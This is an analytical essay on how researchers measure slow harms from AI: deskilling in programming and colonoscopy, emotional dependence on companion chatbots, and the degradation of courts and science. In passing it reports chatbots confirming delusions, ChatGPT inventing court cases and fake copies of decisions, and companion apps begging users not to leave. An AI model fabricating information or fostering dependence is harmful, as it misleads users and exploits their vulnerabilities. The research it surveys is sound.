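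Trials last minutes or weeks, but people develop professional skill over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses records from 2018 to 2025 to study a longer period. They cover 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The study looked for signs of AI use in each person's practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had also been on teams for two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards signs of AI use was associated with better results without AI.

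The study attributes this difference to selection. People who let AI do their practice fail to qualify for the elite contests, while people who use it to learn do qualify. If so, a researcher who studied only the elite contestants would conclude that AI improves skill. The records can't prove that AI caused either pattern, because people who were already losing interest may have started letting AI do the work.

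Large studies of this kind are rare. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that logs of AI use can contain millions of observations but usually don't show what anyone learned, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Some teaching software records both use and learning, because its makers designed it to track every step a pupil takes.

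Even a small experiment needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI, and Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding one. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. A survey that tests people at home would have the same problem but no screen recordings to check.

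### From missed adenomas to deaths

For colonoscopy, researchers can estimate how many deaths a loss of skill would cause. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (2014), Corley, Jensen and colleagues followed the patients of 136 American specialists for up to ten years. They found 712 bowel cancers that appeared at least six months after a colonoscopy, and 147 deaths from such cancers. Each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 5% lower risk of a fatal cancer.

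If that relation also works in reverse, each point lost divides the risk of a fatal cancer by 0.95, and a fall of six points does so six times:

*relative risk after a 6-point fall = (1 ÷ 0.95)⁶ ≈ 1.36*

A 6-point fall would therefore raise the risk of a fatal later cancer by about 36%. This increase ranges from 20% to 45% across the confidence interval around the 5%, and from 9% to 71% across the interval around the Polish fall.

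The deaths that Corley and colleagues recorded amount to about 16 a year for every 100,000 patients, so a 36% increase would mean about six more. As with resistant infections, which have a similar relative risk, nobody could say which six. The calculation also rests on seven assumptions:

1. AI caused the whole fall in detection. The change in patients after Poland suspended screening may have caused some or all of it.
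2. The fall lasts. Corley and colleagues calculated detection rates from colonoscopies over 13 years, while the Polish researchers looked at three months. If doctors soon recover, few patients are affected.
3. A doctor whose rate drops becomes as risky as one whose rate was always low. Doctors who find few adenomas may also be worse at removing them completely, and there is no obvious reason why AI would affect that.
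4. Each point matters equally, whatever rate the doctor starts from. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025) describes a study of 789 Polish doctors that casts doubt on this. Among doctors who started below 26%, those who improved had patients with fewer later cancers (31.8 a year per 100,000, compared with 40.7). Among those who started higher, improvement made no clear difference. The 6-point fall runs from one side of that threshold to the other.
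5. The missed adenomas were as dangerous as the ones doctors usually find. This is probably the weakest assumption. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy in the Polish study, so the doctors may have missed mostly small, low-risk ones.
6. Results from California apply to these patients. Corley and colleagues used detection rates from routine screening, whereas the Polish colonoscopies were diagnostic. That difference may not matter much, since Anderson (2025), in *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR*, reports that rates from all colonoscopies predict later cancer about as well. But many of the Polish patients were under 50, and younger people have fewer cancers to prevent.
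7. The doctors are working without AI. If a hospital leaves it on, the loss of unaided skill matters mainly when the software fails or misses something.

Most of these assumptions, if wrong, would make the 36% figure too high, so it is a poor basis for estimating deaths. The same caution applies to claims that AI saves lives by finding more adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the technology, notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

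But researchers could test nearly all of the assumptions with records that hospitals already keep. They could follow the Polish patients for ten years and count their cancers. They could also look for other doctors whose detection rates have fallen, with or without AI, and see what happened to their patients. NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate* describes an earlier Polish study that followed 146,860 patients to find out whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

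### Why everyday judgement is harder to count

Colonoscopy comes close to meeting all five requirements of a count. The unit is a colonoscopy in which the doctor finds an adenoma, and a laboratory confirms what the doctor removed. Each doctor's earlier rate provides a baseline, and days without AI allow a test of unaided skill. Some health systems also link performance to later illness. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* covers 172,536 people and links each hospital's detection rate to 1,236 later cancers and 211 deaths. Hospitals with high detection rates performed 29% of the colonoscopies but accounted for 15% of the deaths.

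If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and follows its advice, no test can show a week later whether she was right. Even if she regrets the decision, she may have judged well on what she knew at the time. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about life choices and ethical questions, which have no agreed answers against which to check the person or the chatbot.

Researchers could still test the parts of judgement that have right answers. They might ask people to find the flaw in an argument or recognise when a graph is misleading, and compare heavy users of AI with similar people who use it less. IQ tests are also an incomplete measure of mental ability, but they were good enough to reveal the damage from lead.

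Researchers needed the figure of 5% per point to convert detection rates into deaths. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many bad loans, missed diagnoses or foolish votes follow when a population scores one point lower on a test of reasoning, so a lower score can't yet be converted into a count of harm. Researchers could count the lost points themselves, as they did for lead, but they would still have to persuade people that the points matter.

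National and international tests could provide part of the baseline. The best known is PISA, in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests the reading, maths and science of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. Pupils took the 2022 tests before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, so the results show what they could do without it. The OECD also tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. The last two rounds were about ten years apart, so a decline that began in 2024 might not show up until the 2030s.

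These tests are much better for setting a baseline than for finding the cause of a change. The average maths score in OECD countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect. If scores fall again, AI will be only one of several possible causes.

A national average can also hide a loss among heavy users. If one pupil in five depended on AI so much that their reading scores fell by 10 points, the average would fall by only two points, which is within many countries' margin of error. The tests would be more useful if they also recorded how each pupil uses AI, preferably from logs as well as questionnaires. Researchers could then follow the same pupils over time and see whether the heaviest users fell behind.

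### How much researchers have looked

Deskilling has received very little attention at the main AI conferences. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading machine learning and language technology conferences between 2022 and 2025, and found none on deskilling and two on addiction to AI. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers were about cognitive or mental health, while more than 2,000 were about AI safety in general.

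Suggested reasons include commercial incentives and the difficulty of seeing such harms early. A researcher can check a single reply for hate speech, but has to follow a person for months to detect a loss of skill.

The survey overstates the neglect because it leaves out medical and education journals, where researchers are more likely to publish such work. The colonoscopy studies, for example, appeared in medical journals. A keyword search can also miss relevant papers that use different words. The survey is still good evidence that the people who build and test AI systems have rarely measured this harm, so we can't infer much about its size from the lack of findings at their conferences.

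The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is much more informative, because the researchers looked for a lasting change and could have detected a large one. They detected the improvement of nearly eight points that AI gave the inexperienced doctors, so they should also have detected a lasting loss of that size among the experienced doctors, who did more colonoscopies. The trial is therefore evidence against such a loss, at least for this software and this skill. It provides little evidence about everyday judgement, because spotting polyps is a much narrower skill.

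## Emotional dependence and what conversation records show

A chatbot company's logs are a much better record of exposure than the baby teeth and union files that researchers used to study lead and asbestos. The logs show when each person used the chatbot, for how long, and what both the person and the chatbot wrote.

But the logs are private, and they record only the conversations, so someone has to ask users how they are. If a woman tells a chatbot every night for a year that it is her only friend, the log contains all of it, but it doesn't show whether she has lost touch with her sister or whether she would have been lonelier without the chatbot.

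### What four-week trials found

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a choice of topic (personal, non-personal or free). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

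By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further analysis of the trial, 43% of conversations in the personal condition involved emotional support, compared with about 10% when people chose their own topics. Yet the differences in outcome were tiny. Voice users scored at most about 0.04 lower than text users on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 lower on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but slightly less dependent.

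Even these differences come from an analysis that adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. People talked to the voice versions for longer, so someone who spent six minutes a day on text was keener, relative to others in the same condition, than someone who spent six minutes on voice. The adjustment therefore compares people whom random assignment had not made alike. Li and colleagues' summary of the trial, that the assigned conditions had no significant effect, is safer.

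Time spent had a clearer link with the outcomes. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But something else could explain both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. A man whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

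Another experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an open AI model for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. The researchers varied how friendly each version was by adjusting the model's internal workings. The friendliest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the least friendly was cold and formal.

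The friendlier versions left people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. They had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval extended only 0.05 standard deviations on either side of zero, which is good evidence against a large effect within a month.

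Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. But about a quarter would have shown this pattern if people's scores had drifted up and down at random. A more informative result is that about one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

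So researchers can statistically attribute something close to emotional dependence to AI, although the evidence is only modestly strong. It is less clear that this is harmful, since the friendlier versions did not measurably worsen users' health on average.

Longer trials are scarce. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games, but for only three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion ended up with better wellbeing than students who were not. That is encouraging, but six weeks is short when some people may use these apps for years.

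### Whether loneliness or the chatbot came first

To study longer periods, researchers have followed people who choose how much to use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

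The link was very weak. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. 63% of the original users did not take part in it, which would distort the result if people whose lives had got worse were less willing to answer.

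Lonely people have an obvious reason to use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use did predict more loneliness.

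In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, describes a possible vicious circle in which loneliness leads people to AI, which may then make them lonelier. The claim that loneliness leads people to AI is fairly well supported, but support for the claim that AI makes them lonelier depends on which question the researchers asked. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

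### When heavy use becomes dependence

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system has fairly clearly relied on it too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that emotional support has no equivalent test, because there is no correct amount of comfort. A man who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might be dependent on it, or might simply enjoy it as other people enjoy television. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which some of the most involved players were doing better than lonely people who played casually.

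Clinical scales for addiction measure not only hours of use but also whether people have lost control, need more and more, suffer when they stop, and continue despite the damage. Some of these criteria work well for chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found signs of withdrawal and relapse among users, along with disrupted sleep and schoolwork, which are problems whether or not we call the behavior an addiction.

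Questions about withdrawal are harder to interpret. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. People can have the same symptoms when a close friend moves abroad, and nobody would diagnose that as addiction. A scale that includes distress at separation as a symptom will therefore count some ordinary affection as illness.

Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment to the AI peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and was weaker when the AI was very friendly, whereas a larger dose of an addictive drug usually strengthens dependence.

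Nguyen and colleagues count chatbot use as overreliance if it is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement, regardless of how much someone uses the chatbot. In 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, they found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2%, but visible harm in only 10.5%. So at least five-sixths of the conversations with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. Some of the users may have come to harm later, but the transcripts can't show that.

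### The dispute over diagnostic thresholds

One way to settle the definition would be to count only people with a diagnosis, such as depression or addiction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* acknowledges that a diagnosis provides a threshold, a measurable outcome and a basis for claims about causes. But a diagnosis comes only after the conditions that produced the harm have lasted for months or years. Depression also has many causes, so a company can always blame something other than its product.

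The Centre would have regulators ask whether a particular product feature acts on a known route to harm, without having to prove that the feature had made anyone ill. For example, they might test whether a companion app that begs users not to leave keeps them talking longer than they intended.

Without a threshold, almost any influence could count as harm, since friends, teachers and novelists all change how people think and feel. The Centre accepts that outside influence is a normal part of human development. It draws the line at influence that people could not notice, weigh against their own goals or contest, and at systems that exploit their weaknesses. This principle is reasonable, but a count requires observers to agree most of the time on what crosses the line, and two careful observers could easily disagree about a chatbot's flattery.

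The research on lead suggests a partial solution. Lead researchers added up lost IQ points without deciding which children were "poisoned", and chatbot researchers could similarly measure how far chatbots move the average loneliness score without deciding who is lonely enough to count. This works for loneliness because most people would rather be less lonely, but it works less well for attachment because a higher attachment score isn't clearly worse.

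### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude showed

A much larger study used Anthropic's logs but no questionnaires. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation *could* lead to one of these outcomes.

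A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each type. It also checked for signs that the outcome had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it had occurred |
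|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

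Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, which creates an opportunity for harm, but a good doctor uses that position to help. If a shy man asks Claude to write all his messages to a girlfriend, the transcript would look much the same whether he is giving up control of the relationship or finally managing to say what he means.

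Some users clearly regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and returned to say that the words did not feel like their own. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues needed older conversations to study change over time, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period. They therefore used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Limited retention protects privacy, but it also means that a detailed exposure record can disappear long before a slow harm becomes visible. Selikoff's team, by contrast, could still use union files that were more than twenty years old.

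Among these, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. People were discussing personal matters more, which can explain at most part of the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For instance, if Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about them, and troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the rated ones without becoming more common.

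Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. They also gave above-average ratings when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, but below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values. This makes sense, because people who believe something false don't know it is false. A company that relied on complaints would miss most of these cases.

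### How the classifier changes the count

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a million conversations and that 1,000 of them, or one in 1,000, show real emotional dependence. Its classifier detects 90% of these but also flags 0.5% of the others. It will flag 900 real cases and 4,995 false ones, so about 85% of the alarms are false and the reported total is nearly six times the true one. The company can make the classifier looser or stricter:

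| Setting | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (detects 98%, wrongly flags 2%) | 980 | 19,980 | 20,960 |
| Medium (detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Strict (detects 50%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Depending on the setting, the same conversations give totals that differ by a factor of 20. The strict setting gives the right total only because its errors cancel out. Half of the conversations it flags are false alarms, and it misses half of the real cases. A company that wants to offer help might reasonably prefer the loose setting, while one that wants to publish a reassuring number would choose the strict one.

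Statisticians can correct the total if they know the classifier's error rates:

*true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

For the medium setting, this gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the company believes its false-positive rate is 0.4% when it is 0.5%, the formula gives about 0.21%, more than twice the true figure. People would have to check roughly 20,000 ordinary conversations by hand to reliably tell a false-positive rate of 0.4% from one of 0.5%.

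The count also depends on where the company draws the line between moderate and severe. In the Claude study, 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, had severe reality distortion potential. Including moderate cases raises the number to about 7,200. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That makes it good for describing broad patterns, but a classifier could score this well while often confusing moderate with severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

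Published figures for emotional reliance differ even more widely. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed emotional attachment in a week. The Claude study found moderate or severe reliance in about 3,850 conversations, or 0.26%, while Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 63.2%. These figures cover different products, count different things and set different thresholds, so they don't contradict one another. But someone could quote any of them as the share of people who are "too dependent on AI".

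### What outside researchers can see

Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot's conversations. Outside researchers can read the instructions but have no general right to see those conversations.

The European Union's Digital Services Act may give researchers some access. The law imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental wellbeing. Researchers who pass an official vetting process can then request internal data to study such risks.

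*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act concerns its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the designation also covers conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the European Commission has not settled the point. Researchers might therefore be able to obtain records of people searching for a therapist, but not of people using ChatGPT as one.

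Access has also been slow. The vetting process opened in October 2025, and by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests to various companies but had not yet obtained any data (Brandstätter 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). At least one request has apparently succeeded since, because Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. The law also gives unvetted researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but that is little help in studying private conversations.

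Researchers can bypass the companies by asking users to donate their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations from a survey of 303 users of Character.AI and Replika, of whom 167 agreed to share their chats, 37 of them only as screenshots. People who will show these conversations to a stranger are probably not typical users. But researchers can also ask donors how lonely they are, who they have seen that week and how they are sleeping, and can ask again a year later. Even full access to a company's logs would not give researchers that information.

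## Degraded institutions and the lack of a unit of harm

Suppose a county court starts using AI to summarise evidence and draft rulings, and the average case now takes eight months instead of fourteen. A tenant waiting for her deposit may think the court has improved, while her lawyer may think it has got worse because the judge no longer seems to read the papers. They could study all the court's records and still disagree, since the tenant cares more about speed and the lawyer cares more about how closely the judge considers the case.

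People disagree in the same way about legislatures and newspapers. A parliament that passes few laws may be failing, or it may be protecting the public from bad ones. So harm to institutions has no obvious unit comparable to a death or a lost IQ point.

Even if everyone agreed that a court had declined, it would be hard to show that AI was the reason, because courts also depend on budgets, laws, the quality of judges and the number of people who sue. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) attributes such systemic harm to the actions of many agents, so there is no single culprit. There is also no unexposed group for comparison, since a judge's use of AI affects everyone who comes to court. Researchers have instead measured narrower things, such as mistakes that AI introduces into an institution's work.

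### Invented cases in court filings

Language models sometimes produce false information that looks real, which researchers call hallucination. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

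Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026. An invented decision with a plausible name and quotations is close to a signature harm of language models, because lawyers rarely had a reason to make one up.

The total depends on what a compiler includes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, but it also includes some in which AI use was only alleged. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a broader list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not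 establish that anyone used AI.

A fake citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Because the count depends on courts catching fake citations, it would fall if judges and opposing lawyers checked less carefully, even as the damage grew.

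The total has been growing more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure will probably rise. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right, though some judges may also have stopped mentioning a familiar mistake. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal errors also include arguments that hurt the client, which nobody can find by looking up a citation.

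People representing themselves make up 64% of Lee's entries, compared with 18% for lawyers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases and found that the lawyers responsible overwhelmingly work alone or in small firms. These shares don't show which group errs more often when using AI, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with it. They also leave out people who could not afford a lawyer and presented a better case with a chatbot's help.

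American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. Many are traffic tickets and other matters with few legal citations, but 2,334 decisions worldwide is still small by comparison. That is some evidence that fake citations have not overwhelmed the courts, but it shows very little about whether judges now think less carefully.

### Excess words in scientific papers

Most AI-assisted writing contains nothing as obvious as an invented court case. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found a way to detect it across a whole field. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) They borrowed the idea from estimates of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a crisis with the number expected from earlier years. Their method has five steps:

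1. Calculate the share of abstracts that contain a given word in each year. They used 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.
2. Extend the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate the word's share in 2024 without chatbots. They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it.
3. Compare the actual share with the expected one. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, while "delves" was still rare but 28 times as common as expected.
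4. Separate words about a subject from words of style. The excess words of 2021 were nearly all about the pandemic, while those of 2024 were nearly all stylistic.
5. Repeat the comparison for abstracts that contain at least one word from a set of these style words. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4.

The average, 13.5%, is a minimum for the share of 2024 abstracts written with a language model's help, since some of these abstracts contain none of the words. The method is statistical, so it can't identify which individual abstracts were written with that help.

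It also misses edited abstracts that would have contained a marker word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in their sample contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The extra 17 points must have come from the 67% that would not otherwise have contained it:

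*minimum share edited = (actual − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 25%*

By the end of 2025, an estimated 89% of papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing, based on an analysis of many words in their full text. That includes papers in which AI helped with only one part.

The baseline becomes less reliable every year. Holzwarth and colleagues extend a trend that ended in 2022, but since then scientists may have picked up words that chatbots often use from reading their output, or begun to avoid those words. By 2030 it will be very hard to estimate how often people would have written "delves" if chatbots had never existed.

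Even a perfect version of this method would measure exposure, not harm. A scientist in Seoul who uses a chatbot to correct her English may produce a clearer paper with the same findings. The estimate for 2025 was 85% in South Korea and 28% in the United Kingdom, which suggests that help with English explains much of the difference. Differences in exposure could still be useful. Researchers studying lead poisoning had no unexposed children either, but they learned a great deal by comparing children with more and less lead in their blood.

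### Peer review, public consultations and trust

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar baseline for something closer to harm. They checked whether the works cited in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers existed. A small share of references had always matched no known work, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Counting only the excess over this baseline, they estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

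By August 2025, about one in 370 references in the collection of published biomedical papers was false. Many papers contained a few false references, but not many contained mostly false ones.

Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 biology preprints, papers posted online before peer review, to their published versions. About 85% of the hallucinated references were still there. This is good evidence that peer review fails to catch them, but not that it has got worse. Reviewers have probably never looked up every reference, and they had less reason to before chatbots. The sample also leaves out preprints that no journal published, and reviewers may have rejected some of those for careless work.

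Researchers would need to know how well reviewers did before to detect a decline, and for some kinds of error they do. In an experiment published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers, each with nine planted major errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average. Someone could repeat the experiment with reviewers who use AI and reviewers who don't, and those who use AI might even find more errors.

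Public consultations have a less useful baseline, because people were already faking comments on a huge scale. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. A flood of fake comments today would therefore not be a signature harm of language models, even if the models had written all of them.

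Surveys of trust cover whole institutions, but their results are even harder to connect to AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 20% in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Trust is also a poor measure of an institution's quality, because people can trust a corrupt court or distrust an honest one.

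### Whether institutions still need people

None of these measures shows whether institutions still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues consider that dependence a large part of why institutions serve people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that mistreats its citizens may lose revenue, and soldiers may refuse its orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

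Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Such governments depend less on taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less responsive. They suggest several ways to track a similar loss of dependence on people, but each measure could change for a harmless reason too:

| Proposed measure | Worrying explanation for a rise | Harmless explanation for a rise |
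|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the economy | Workers have lost their bargaining power | AI is doing extra work that nobody did before |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers no longer control their companies | Managers set the goals and check the results |
| Share of popular culture made mainly by AI | People have less influence over culture | More people can make the films they imagined |
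| Complexity of new laws | Citizens can't understand the rules they live under | The laws deal with more complicated subjects |

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they lack external reference points for judging how well most of these systems serve people. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that their framework depends on institutions now serving people well enough to correct mistakes, and that a wrong estimate of this would call the rest of the framework into question. The objection is fair but limited, because a measure that consistently overstates how well institutions serve people can still show that they are getting worse, although it can't show when they will no longer be able to correct mistakes.

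The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of how far AI has taken over social functions, and *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of the power of those who shape AI. But Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there are still no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making.

### Using AI without losing control

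Many proposed measures record how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such measures can't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. A programmer who has AI write all her code may have lost control of her work, or she may be building things she could never have built alone. The paper suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and other studies of users. Researchers could ask users whether they feel in control, and test whether they can predict what the system will do.

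Another suggestion is to test whether officials merely rubber-stamp AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to reject. This would give researchers something to count, like the planted errors in the *BMJ* experiment. A reply to the post warns that such tests favour errors that are easy to define, and could miss an official who spots a mistake but does nothing for fear of liability.

The results could also be hard to interpret. In a hypothetical benefits office, 10% of applications contain an error and officials working alone miss a fifth of them, so the office gets 2% of cases wrong. The office then adopts an AI system that makes errors in only 2% of cases. Officials trust it and miss half of its errors, so the office gets 1% of cases wrong. The officials have become much worse at checking, but the public receives more accurate decisions. Whether the office has degraded depends on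 how much we value human control for its own sake.

Adoption figures can also understate a loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux model decisions in terms of coalitions, which matter, for example, in a committee of nine where five votes carry a motion. If three members always follow an AI system's advice, the advice needs only two of the other six votes to win, while its opponents need five of the six to defeat it. A survey would show only that a third of the committee relied on AI.

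Sharma and colleagues suggest that such habits could spread through competition. If teams that leave value judgements to AI also work faster, they may outcompete teams that don't, and important work would gradually reflect people's values less. Their study of Claude conversations can't show whether this is happening, because it did not follow teams or compare their success.

### What indices of democracy and corruption can measure

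Political scientists have published scores for democracy and corruption for decades, even though people disagree about what a good democracy is and most bribes go unrecorded. This is strong evidence that it is possible to measure the decline of an institution.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on specific questions. For example, experts rate how often a country's highest court merely follows the government's wishes in important cases, on a five-point scale from "always" to "never". V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are unusually harsh or unreliable, partly by comparing their ratings of the same imaginary countries.

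People disagree about what democracy means, so V-Dem publishes five main indices, each based on a different definition. A similar project for courts could score speed and care separately, so the tenant and her lawyer could each use the score that mattered to them.

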